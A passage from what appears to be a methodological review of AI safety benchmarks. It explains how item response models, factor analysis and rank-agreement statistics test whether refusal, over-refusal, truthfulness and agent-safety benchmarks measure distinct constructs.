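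### One trait or two

A benchmark's total score hides which items each model passed. Desai and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of benchmarks item by item, using the 37 benchmarks that mark each item right or wrong. They used the simplest model from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each AI model's level on a trait together with each item's difficulty. The probability that model m passes item i is

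1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's level and b is the item's difficulty. A model whose level equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one that is a unit higher passes 73% of the time. The test for two benchmarks runs as follows:

1. Cut the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller, pool the results and set aside 20% of them.
2. Fit a one-trait version to the rest, in which each model has a single level for both benchmarks.
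3. Fit a two-trait version, in which each model has a separate level for each benchmark.
4. Use both versions to predict the results that were set aside, and measure accuracy by AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
5. Subtract the one-trait AUC from the two-trait AUC.

Suppose model X refuses 90% of direct harmful requests and 40% of fictional ones, while model Y refuses 60% and 70%. With equal numbers of items, both refuse 65% overall. The one-trait version gives both models the same level, so it predicts the same result for them on every item. The two-trait version can predict that X will do better on direct requests and Y on fictional ones. If X refused 90% of direct requests and 70% of fictional ones, and Y refused 60% and 40%, one level per model would be enough. The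 extra levels don't automatically improve the predictions, because they are tested on answers that weren't used to fit either version.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both on the same capability construct | 0.012 |
| Both on the same safety construct | 0.032 |
| Both on refusal | 0.021 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gain from using separate traits is more than twice as large within safety constructs as within capability constructs, which is consistent with the correlations. The gain for refusal benchmarks is larger than for capability benchmarks, but much smaller than for refusal and over-refusal benchmarks together, which tend to rank models in opposite orders.

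All these gains look small partly because both versions also estimate each item's difficulty, which alone predicts many of the results. The published intervals are narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for safety) because they come from resampling items, so they don't show how much the gain would change with a different set of models.

The item test and the correlations sometimes conflict. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.57 with a test of matching database records, yet adding a second trait to the item model produced a gain of 0.063 for the pair, as much as for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat neither result as decisive when the two conflict. The item model also assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, which may be false for many safety benchmarks.

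A group that runs this test should first split one old benchmark into random halves and measure the gain between them. The halves shouldn't need separate traits, so their gain is a baseline for judging the gain between the old benchmark and the new one.

### Shared format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a shared scoring format explains agreement between benchmarks better than a shared construct does. They tried to predict the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the pair shared a construct and whether it shared a scoring format. They used a partial Mantel test, a regression in which each pair of benchmarks is one data point.

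| How they coded format | Weight of shared format | Weight of shared construct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or AI grader | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| AI grader or anything else | 0.526 | −0.058 |

With three kinds of format, both facts helped, and format had twice the weight. With only two kinds, the effect of construct vanished.

The second result is weaker than it looks because the benchmarks that use an AI grader are nearly the same ones that measure refusal, so format and construct are hard to separate. According to the paper's list of scoring rules, an AI grader marks all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks.

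Only two kinds of benchmark pair can help show whether scores correlate because of shared format or shared subject matter. The first kind pairs reasoning benchmarks with comprehension benchmarks, which share a format under the two-way coding but may correlate because both measure general capability. The second kind pairs other benchmarks with the only multiple-choice refusal test, which comes from SG-Bench. That test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks, and it correlated at 0.50 with law school admission questions. A method effect would produce this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

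The bias benchmarks, several of which score race and gender separately, provide cleaner evidence. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, gender scores from two different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Instead, the correlations within a benchmark were higher by 0.72 on average. Because the benchmarks differ in both task and scoring, this shows the effect of a benchmark's whole design.

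A group should therefore vary the format before it claims to measure a new construct. For the fourth refusal benchmark, it could write each request both directly and as fiction, and test each version in two formats. In the free-text format, the model writes a reply and an AI grader marks it. In the other, the model chooses between a refusal and a helpful reply. If fictional framing matters, the two fiction scores should agree with each other more closely than the two free-text scores do.

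Changing the format can also change what the benchmark measures, since a model that picks the refusal from a list might not refuse when it writes its own reply. Campbell and Fiske note that the line between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure. A smaller change is to keep the free-text replies and vary only the grader. The group marks both benchmarks with grader A, then one with A and the other with B. If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.5, some of the original agreement probably came from grader A's biases, though a noisier grader B could also lower the correlation.

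Desai and colleagues replaced the grader on four benchmarks at once and found little change. Their result rules out a peculiarity of the first grader as the explanation, but not a bias that both graders share.

### Twelve models and four agent benchmarks

The check of agent benchmarks mentioned earlier, by Li and colleagues, found no sign that the four benchmarks rank models alike. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents resist planted instructions. AgentHarm uses harmful tasks, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

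Some models ranked very differently on different benchmarks. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm (0.74, where higher is less safe) and the best on AgentDojo (0.40). GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 on AgentHarm but 1.00, the worst possible score, on AgentDojo.

To summarise agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the ranks are added up for each model. If four benchmarks agree perfectly on 11 models, the totals run from 4 to 44. If the rankings cancel out, every total is close to 24. W is the variance of the totals divided by the largest variance they could have:

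W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models and S is the sum of squared differences between the totals and their mean. Tied ranks need a correction. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94.

It is easy to read 0.10 as slight agreement, but unrelated rankings don't give a W of zero. Legendre (2005), in *Species Associations*, an article on ecological statistics, gives the relation between W and the average Spearman correlation over all pairs, which can be rearranged as

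average correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1)

For m = 4 and W = 0.10, the average correlation between pairs of rankings is (0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.20. The lowest possible average for four rankings is −0.33, because they can't all be opposites of one another. Four unrelated rankings would have a W of about 0.25. The p-value of 0.94 means that about 94% of random sets of four rankings would agree at least this well.

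The result is consistent with four independent dimensions of safety, as Li and colleagues say, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

*The test can miss real agreement.* One model lacked an AgentHarm score, so W covers only 11 models. With four benchmarks and 11 models, the average correlation has to reach about 0.28 for the standard test to detect agreement. If the true average were 0.28, the test would miss it about half the time. Legendre's simulations show that this test detects agreement too rarely when there are few rankings, and that shuffling the ranks gives a more accurate p-value. The more accurate p-value would hardly change the conclusion for a W below the chance level.

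*InjecAgent barely ranked the models.* Ten of the 11 models scored exactly 0.00, and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50. W excludes a twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 0.42. We calculated Kendall's tau, the measure based on pairs of models, between InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench from the published scores. It is 0.43 on the 11 models and 0.03 when Llama 4 Maverick is included.

*An average hides the pairs.* Calculating Spearman correlations from the published scores, with tied models sharing an average rank, gives these figures for the three benchmarks that do separate the models:

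| Pair | Correlation across 11 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.76 |
| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | −0.32 | −0.77 to 0.35 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.63 | −0.89 to −0.05 |

These three pairs average −0.22. Adding the three pairs that involve InjecAgent brings the average to about −0.02, so the published −0.20 probably depends on how ties were handled.

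The intervals are too wide to support independence. The last pair's correlation of −0.63 is evidence against it, because one ranking would partly predict the other. Li and colleagues found the same negative relation, but it was not significant after they corrected for testing six pairs. W measures only positive agreement, so it can't distinguish this case from unrelated rankings. Two exactly opposite rankings have a W of zero, although each can be worked out from the other.

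Most pairs of benchmarks were not expected to agree. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent are meant to measure the same thing. The other five pairs compare different kinds of risk, so a low correlation would support discriminant validity. This leaves one test of convergence, which is almost useless because of InjecAgent's tied scores.

The study provides good reason not to use one agent benchmark as a summary of agent safety. GPT-5.4's scores of 0.04 and 1.00 are too far apart for noise to explain the difference.

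### Finding the cause of low agreement

Suppose the fourth refusal benchmark correlates at 0.30 with one of the older ones. That correlation could have at least four causes, and each needs a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Correct the correlation for both benchmarks' reliability | The corrected correlation is much higher |
| Different formats | Put both sets of requests into the same format | Agreement rises |
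| A loosely defined construct | Have people sort both sets of items by written definitions, then score each type separately | The benchmarks agree on the types of item they share |
| Different constructs | Find or build a second measure of the proposed construct, using another method | The new score agrees with it better than with the old benchmarks |

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. If the two benchmarks' reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, correcting for noise raises the correlation only from 0.30 to 0.35 (0.30/√0.72), so noise explains little of why the correlation is low. Li and colleagues made a similar check on AgentDojo, which sets its tasks in several simulated workplaces. Rankings from four of these workplaces agreed closely with one another (Kendall's tau of 0.76 to 0.92), so AgentDojo's disagreement with the other benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of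 tasks.

The third check matters because "refusal" can cover different things. One benchmark might count a reply that declines but adds a helpful hint as a refusal, while another counts it as help. One might include requests for medical advice that the other's builders consider harmless. People who don't know which benchmark an item came from should do the sorting. If the two benchmarks agree at 0.7 on the fraud and weapons requests that both include, and the disagreement comes from medical requests, the group has found a difference in scope. It could then describe its benchmark as a test of medical refusals, a narrower and more useful claim.

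Some constructs deliberately combine measures that need not correlate with one another. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, each of which matters separately. A developer could similarly define safety as a list of things a model must not do. Weak correlations between the benchmarks for those items would not be a flaw, but the developer would have to justify including each item by the harm it concerns.

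The last check is the hardest and the most likely to be skipped. A benchmark that passes the first three has a repeatable score that differs from the others, but so did the apology counter. To show that the score reflects willingness to help with fictional requests, the group needs other evidence of that willingness. For example, people could hold long role-play conversations with each model and record how often it gives usable instructions. If the models that do badly on the benchmark also do badly in these conversations, and the old refusal scores don't match the role-play results as well, there is some support for the claim that the benchmark measures something new.

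### Comparing the text of the prompts

Comparing the prompts in different benchmarks takes much less computation than running models on them. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared five sets of safety prompts this way in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*. They used an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They reduced the lists to two dimensions and sorted the prompts into six clusters, which mostly corresponded to topics such as hate, self-harm, weapons and privacy. The datasets emphasized different topics. For instance, GretelAI's prompts were mainly about privacy, while WildGuardMix had many about self-harm.

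The silhouette score measures how well the clusters are separated. For each prompt, the score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The average score was 0.47, which corresponds roughly to a prompt being about half as far from the prompts in its own cluster as from those in the nearest other cluster.

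This figure probably overstates the separation, since the researchers chose the settings partly to make it high. It also measures how distinct the topics are from one another, so it could be high even if two benchmarks covered all the same topics. Some of the apparent differences in meaning could be differences in style, because three of the datasets had median prompt lengths of 55 to 136 characters and the other two had medians above 700.

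Bennion and colleagues describe their result as a measure of "benchmark orthogonality", but they ran no models on the prompts. Benchmarks with different text can still measure nearly the same thing. For example, MMLU-Pro and BBH, the near-duplicates mentioned earlier, have little content in common. Training may make a model similarly cautious about weapons and self-harm, and refusal benchmarks on the two topics would then rank models in nearly the same order.

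Prompts with the same meaning can also get different results. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares five wordings of each harmful request. For roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the requests, whether a model refused depended on the wording. On average, testing one wording found only 53% of the requests that a model would help with in at least one of the five. This share was 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing one wording therefore misses more unsafe behaviour in some models than in others, and changing the wording could alter the models' ranking.

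Text comparison is still useful at the start of a project for finding copied items and missing topics. For each new prompt, the group can find the most similar prompt in the old benchmarks and have someone read the closest pairs. If 60 of the 300 fictional requests are old requests with a sentence about a novelist added at the start, the group can report the correlation with and without them to show how much of the agreement with the old benchmarks comes from the reused requests.

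## Looking for shared factors behind safety scores

A suite of eight benchmarks has 28 pairwise correlations, and a new benchmark adds eight more. Someone who reads them one at a time can easily miss that a few underlying dimensions account for most of them. Factor analysis estimates these dimensions, called factors, from all the correlations at once. The research group can then check how much variation in its new score the suite's existing factors don't explain.

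### From correlations to loadings

Suppose the developer's three old refusal benchmarks, A, B and C, correlate at 0.72 (A and B), 0.63 (A and C) and 0.56 (B and C). The simplest explanation is one factor, perhaps general caution, that affects all three. Each benchmark's correlation with the factor is its loading. If nothing else connects two benchmarks, their correlation is the product of their loadings, so the three correlations determine the three loadings:

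loading of A = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = √0.81 = 0.9

In the same way, B's loading is 0.8 and C's is 0.7. The square of a benchmark's loading, called its communality, is the share of its variance that the factor explains. It is 0.81 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.49 for C. The rest is the benchmark's uniqueness, which combines random error with anything repeatable that no other benchmark in the set measures.

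One factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so testing whether one factor explains the scores takes at least four benchmarks. For example, say benchmarks A, B and C have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the factor. If the new refusal benchmark correlates at 0.54 with A, its loading must be 0.54/0.9, or 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.48 with B and 0.42 with C. If those last two correlations are instead 0.20 and 0.15, one factor is not enough.

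For any number of benchmarks and uncorrelated factors, the equation is

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where R is the correlation matrix, Λ has a row of loadings for each benchmark and a column for each factor, and Ψ has the uniquenesses on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Software looks for the loadings that reproduce the observed correlations most closely.

### What the new benchmark must show

Noise also produces a high uniqueness, so the group has to make the same subtraction as with R² in the first section:

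new and repeatable share = reliability − communality

The fourth benchmark has a loading of 0.6, so the existing factor accounts for 0.36 of its variance (its communality). The variance that is repeatable but outside that factor is 0.54 if the benchmark's reliability is 0.90, but only 0.04 if its reliability is 0.40.

With two uncorrelated factors, the communality is the sum of the squared loadings. Loadings of 0.7 and 0.2 give 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53. If the factors correlate at 0.65, the communality also includes 2 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.18, which raises it to 0.71. Leaving out that term would make the benchmark look much more distinct from existing ones than it is.

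A new construct often won't produce a new factor. Factors account for correlations between benchmarks, so a property that only one benchmark measures is counted in that benchmark's uniqueness, even if the property is real. If the fourth benchmark is the only one that uses fiction, adding it probably won't change the number of factors, but that doesn't make it redundant. To find a "fiction" factor, the group would need at least two other measures of the same behaviour, preferably using different methods, such as the role-play conversations suggested in the last section. The group could also get an extra factor by entering three parts of its own benchmark as separate scores, but that factor could reflect the author, style and grader the parts share.

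### How many factors, and which way they point

Most rules for choosing the number of factors begin with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variance along one dimension, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. If four benchmarks all correlate at 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is 2.5 and the other three are 0.5 each, so one dimension accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the variance.

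Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single benchmark. But chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. For eight unrelated benchmarks run on 20 models, the largest is typically about 2, and with 134 models it is still about 1.4. Parallel analysis corrects for this:

1. Generate many sets of random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each set.
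3. Keep a factor only if its observed eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank.

Wang and colleagues ran a parallel analysis on five scores from 18 models. It kept no factors, so they made no claim about underlying dimensions. With so few models, this result doesn't show that the scores are independent.

Researchers also check how well a given number of factors reproduces the correlations. Two common fit indices are RMSEA and CFI. RMSEA measures the remaining error and should be below about 0.06. CFI measures the improvement over assuming that all the benchmarks are unrelated, and should be above 0.95. Both tend to improve as factors are added, even if the extra factors describe noise.

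Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, show how misleading this can be. They fitted six possible structures to answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of a public capability leaderboard, and tested how well each predicted answers they had held back. AUC, as before, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These are five of the six structures:

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-back answers |
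|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General factor plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General factor plus six correlated ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA but almost the worst predictions. Hardy and colleagues based their later analyses on a structure that did well on both measures, with a general factor and six unrelated ones. They also warn that many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few base models.

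After choosing the number of factors, researchers choose a rotation. Suppose benchmark A loads at 0.8 on one factor and zero on another, and B does the reverse. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes A's loadings to 0.57 and 0.57 and B's to −0.57 and 0.57. The two benchmarks still correlate at zero, and each communality is still 0.64, so the data fit both versions equally well. Researchers usually pick the rotation in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, because those factors are easiest to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate.

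The choice of rotation can therefore change a factor's name but not the share of the new score that the factors explain together. The group can measure that share without deciding whether a factor is "caution" or "strictness".

### Factor studies of capability benchmarks

Researchers first applied these methods to capability benchmarks, and they disagreed about the number of factors.

- Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. A rule that balances fit against simplicity gave three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning), which explained 82% of the variance.
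- Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, along with a weaker one for knowledge and reading.
- Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks. They kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variance.

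*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also reports a single general factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, the general knowledge test, so a strong general factor is unsurprising. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, dialogue and ethical judgement, which makes separate factors more likely to appear.

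The number of factors also depends on the rule used to choose it. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, is very lenient for a table of 60 models and 44 tasks, because more than 15 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance even if the tasks were unrelated. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis suggested one factor, but they added a second because one alone fitted badly. Burnell and colleagues' three factors also fitted badly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as they expected with so few models. A "three-factor" result therefore describes one set of tests and models under one rule.

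Maimon and colleagues' factors changed little when they removed 30% of the models at random and repeated the analysis; the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. They also prefer factor analysis to principal component analysis, for much the same reason as Kearns. Across 13 models, the average of their factor scores correlated at 0.73 with human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.28 for the principal components. But a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86, so this comparison is a weak argument for using factors to predict human preferences.

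They also propose a score for how new a task is, which averages several checks:

- whether the other tasks predict its results (a correlation above 0.90 or an R² above 0.80 counts as redundancy)
- whether the existing factors reproduce its results, and whether it loads on any of them above 0.3
- whether adding it turns the factors by more than 15 degrees.

When they left out each of the 44 tasks in turn, sentiment classification came out as redundant, while GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and TruthfulQA came out as new. The checks are useful but don't test reliability. A benchmark scored by coin toss would load on none of the factors, and the factors would reproduce its results badly. Both results would count as signs of novelty. Their R² threshold is also only slightly above chance, since 43 unrelated tasks would explain on average 43/59, or 73%, of the variance across 60 models.

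### Item response models with more than one trait

Factor analysis usually starts from total scores. Item response theory starts from individual answers, so it can also find several traits within one benchmark. The simple version in the last section gave all items the same power to separate models. The two-parameter version gives each item its own:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the model's level and b is the item's difficulty. The new term, a, is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that difficulty. If a is 0.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 62% of the time, and a model one unit below passes 38% of the time. If a is 2, they pass 88% and 12% of the time, so the item distinguishes the two models much better. Researchers also build shorter tests this way, by selecting the most informative items, as in *Efficient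 Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026).

With two traits, each item has two discriminations, and a constant d sets how easy it is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))

Suppose θ₁ is general caution and θ₂ is the tendency to treat a fictional request like a real one. A fictional item might have a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2 and d = 0. A model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 would decline it 27% of the time, and a model with θ₁ = −1 and θ₂ = 1 would decline it 73% of the time. The first model would be more likely than the second to decline a direct request with a₂ = 0.

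In an exploratory analysis, every item may depend on every trait, and the researcher names the traits afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which trait. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) favors confirmatory analysis because the data can reject a structure fixed in advance, whereas the analysis itself produces exploratory dimensions. The fourth benchmark's builders could use a confirmatory analysis to test whether direct and fictional requests need separate traits.

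All these methods need many models. Psychologists usually have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items, while AI researchers have the reverse. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 sets of conditions. They found that traditional estimation methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

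### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The largest analysis of this kind on safety benchmarks is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026). They ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every AI model one trait level per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis, with oblimin rotation, on the 134 AI models that had a valid score for every item.

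| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32, very poor |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88, below the usual 0.95 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

They chose three factors and named them from the benchmarks that loaded on each:

- *Refusal strictness.* HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all contain harmful requests, load on one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, loads on the other.
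- *Truthfulness.* TruthfulQA loads here, together with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
- *Contextual harm.* This factor consists of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

Refusal strictness is almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, which is the clearest finding for a developer. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.85 to 0.92, entirely above the group's redundancy threshold of 0.8, but they aren't independent, since Alibaba's Qwen models alone make up 36 of the original 192. If the panel were equivalent to only 30 independent models, the interval would be 0.78 to 0.95. The overlap is still much better established than any correlation from a panel of a dozen models.

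A correlation of 0.89 between SORRY-Bench and HarmBench leaves 21% of the variance unshared (1 − 0.89²). If SORRY-Bench's reliability were 0.95, about 16% of its variance would be repeatable but not shared with HarmBench. A developer who only wants to rank models by refusal has little need for both benchmarks, but that 16% could still matter for a particular kind of request.

AHB is the benchmark in this set closest to our fictional requests, because it tests whether models still refuse when the style of a harmful request changes. It loads on the same factor as the more ordinary refusal benchmarks. For the group with the fourth benchmark, this is a warning that an unusual style may not be enough to measure anything new.

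### Whether the third factor is real

The evidence is strong for more than one factor but weaker for exactly three. Parallel analysis kept three factors when matched to the researchers' method of factor analysis, but only two when based on principal components. RMSEA was not good for any number of factors. The high CFI for three factors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis fits 21 free loadings to only 28 correlations.

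Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the result by fitting item response models with one to four traits directly to the answers. They tested each version on AI models left out of the fitting, which is harder than predicting missing answers from AI models already included. The second trait improved the log-likelihood, a measure of predictive accuracy, by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286. The two-trait version scored best on BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers conclude that at least two dimensions are robust and use the third to describe additional structure.

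The truthfulness and contextual harm factors also depend on two benchmarks each. AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate at 0.58, which could come from two loadings of 0.76 or from loadings of 0.97 and 0.60. Only the two benchmarks' correlations with the rest of the suite can distinguish these possibilities. Removing either benchmark would probably remove the factor. The researchers say in an online summary, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, that they "eyeballed" the factor names and that the names need more validation.

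The paper's list of graders suggests another explanation for the three groups:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | AI language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

The benchmarks group more closely by type of scorer than by stated purpose. The paper lists five of the eight as tests of refusing harmful requests, but only three of these load on refusal strictness. The other two, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, are the only ones of the five not graded by a language model. AdvBench falls in the same group as the only other benchmark whose scorer relies on set phrases.

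There are 210 ways to divide eight benchmarks into groups of four, two and two, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the match was noticed only after the factors were known, and it depends on treating a similarity measure and a classifier as one type. Scoring also can't be the whole explanation, since refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65 despite their different scorers. AdvBench may measure much the same refusal as HarmBench, but with a method that treats some models' wording differently.

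Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mention imperfect graders and suggest that lenient grading might explain an oddity in HarmBench's items, but they don't discuss whether scoring could explain the factors. Checking this would be easy because it needs no new answers from the models. Someone could have a language model grade the stored AdvBench answers and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench moved to the refusal factor, "contextual harm" would be mostly a method effect, like the format effects in the last section.

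Some scorers are also less repeatable than others. When the same models answered again, the TruthfulQA score changed on a median of 25% of items, against 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. Totals over hundreds of items vary much less than scores on single answers, but a factor based on only two benchmarks is more affected by noise in one of them.

### BenchMIRT and the choice of benchmarks

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, applied an item response model with several traits to 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks covered general reasoning and ten covered safety, but the analysis didn't use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch gave the same two dimensions.

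Six of the ten safety benchmarks, including HarmBench and the jailbreak test StrongReject, had absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension. The published correlations are negative, but the direction of an estimated dimension is arbitrary. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with the same dimension, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more, and at about 0.81 if they share nothing else. The published correlations are somewhat inflated because Ai2 estimated the dimension from the same benchmarks, but they still suggest that the six rank models similarly.

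The other four benchmarks fitted less well. XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless requests, correlated with both dimensions. ToxiGen, a test of toxic content, correlated only weakly with either, as expected for a nearly saturated benchmark (the average score was 92%). BBQ scores rose with general reasoning and WMDP scores fell with it, but neither correlated much with the safety dimension.

Ai2 found a single safety dimension, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a separate truthfulness factor. These results don't contradict each other, because none of Ai2's ten safety benchmarks tests truthfulness, so its analysis could not have found such a factor. Ai2 also included six reasoning benchmarks, which made a reasoning dimension almost certain. It acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models it analyzed date from March 2025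 or earlier.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-back answers, compared with 70% for a simple rule that assumed a model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. That rule ignores differences in difficulty between questions, so part of the gain probably comes from estimating difficulty rather than from separating two traits. The plain average score ranked models on held-back questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did, but BenchMIRT can also identify which questions belong together. It showed that HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, had much less to do with safety than the rest of the benchmark.

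### Several traits inside HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues studied HarmBench in more detail, using the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. These were 199 direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 requests set in a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text ("copyright"). If the score measures a single tendency to refuse, one trait should predict the answers about as well as several traits.

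They hid 20% of the answers, fitted each version to the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. They compared the versions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a version gave to the hidden answer. A lower log-loss means better predictions.

| Version | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One trait, two parameters per item | 0.470 |
| One trait, plus a minimum pass rate for each item | 0.322 |
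| Three traits, found by the software | 0.284 |
| Three traits: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, one per topic of harm | 0.255 |

The fair comparison is between the best one-trait result, 0.322, and the three-trait result, 0.258. The probability given to the correct outcome for a typical answer rises from about 72% to 77%. The three-trait version did better in all five splits. Using 0.470 for the comparison would exaggerate the difference, because that score probably reflects trouble fitting the version that produced it. An even simpler version, in which all items have the same discrimination, scored 0.330.

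The version with seven traits predicted almost exactly as well as the version with three, so the results are enough to reject a single trait but not to establish how many there are. Stewart and colleagues prefer three because that version needs fewer parameters.

The copyright items differ most from the others. The standard and contextual traits correlate at 0.785, while the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. A model that can't remember a protected text, such as song lyrics, passes these items without refusing anything. Stewart and colleagues think the correlations are lower because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it, and less on whether it recognises a harmful request.

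Without the copyright items, a model with two traits still predicted better than a model with one, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This gain of 0.015 is much smaller than the 0.064 for the full benchmark, and the paper doesn't claim that it establishes two separate constructs.

They also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same estimated level of refusal. If one trait explained every answer, these models should pass each item equally often. On 13 items, the difference between the developers was larger than chance would explain. When the researchers matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items, only one item still showed such a difference. Part of the difference between developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of items into one score. But matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences, because the scores include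 the items being tested.

These results apply to one way of grading HarmBench, with two AI graders and a strict pass mark. The hidden answers also came from models that the researchers had used in the fitting, so the test doesn't show how well three traits would predict a new model's answers. The separation of the copyright items is the best-supported result because Ai2 also found it with a different set of models.

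### One benchmark with several constructs, two benchmarks with one

HarmBench seems to measure several traits, yet its total score nearly duplicates SORRY-Bench's. This is possible because a correlation between totals shows only that two benchmarks combine traits in a similar way. For example, if someone split HarmBench randomly in half, each half would contain all three kinds of item, and the two totals would correlate very highly.

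The two studies may also have used different parts of HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept 296 items, 196 of them standard. The remaining 100 are too few to include all the contextual and copyright items. If the study left out the copyright items, the correlation of 0.89 applies only to the more uniform part of the benchmark, and the full version might agree less closely with SORRY-Bench.

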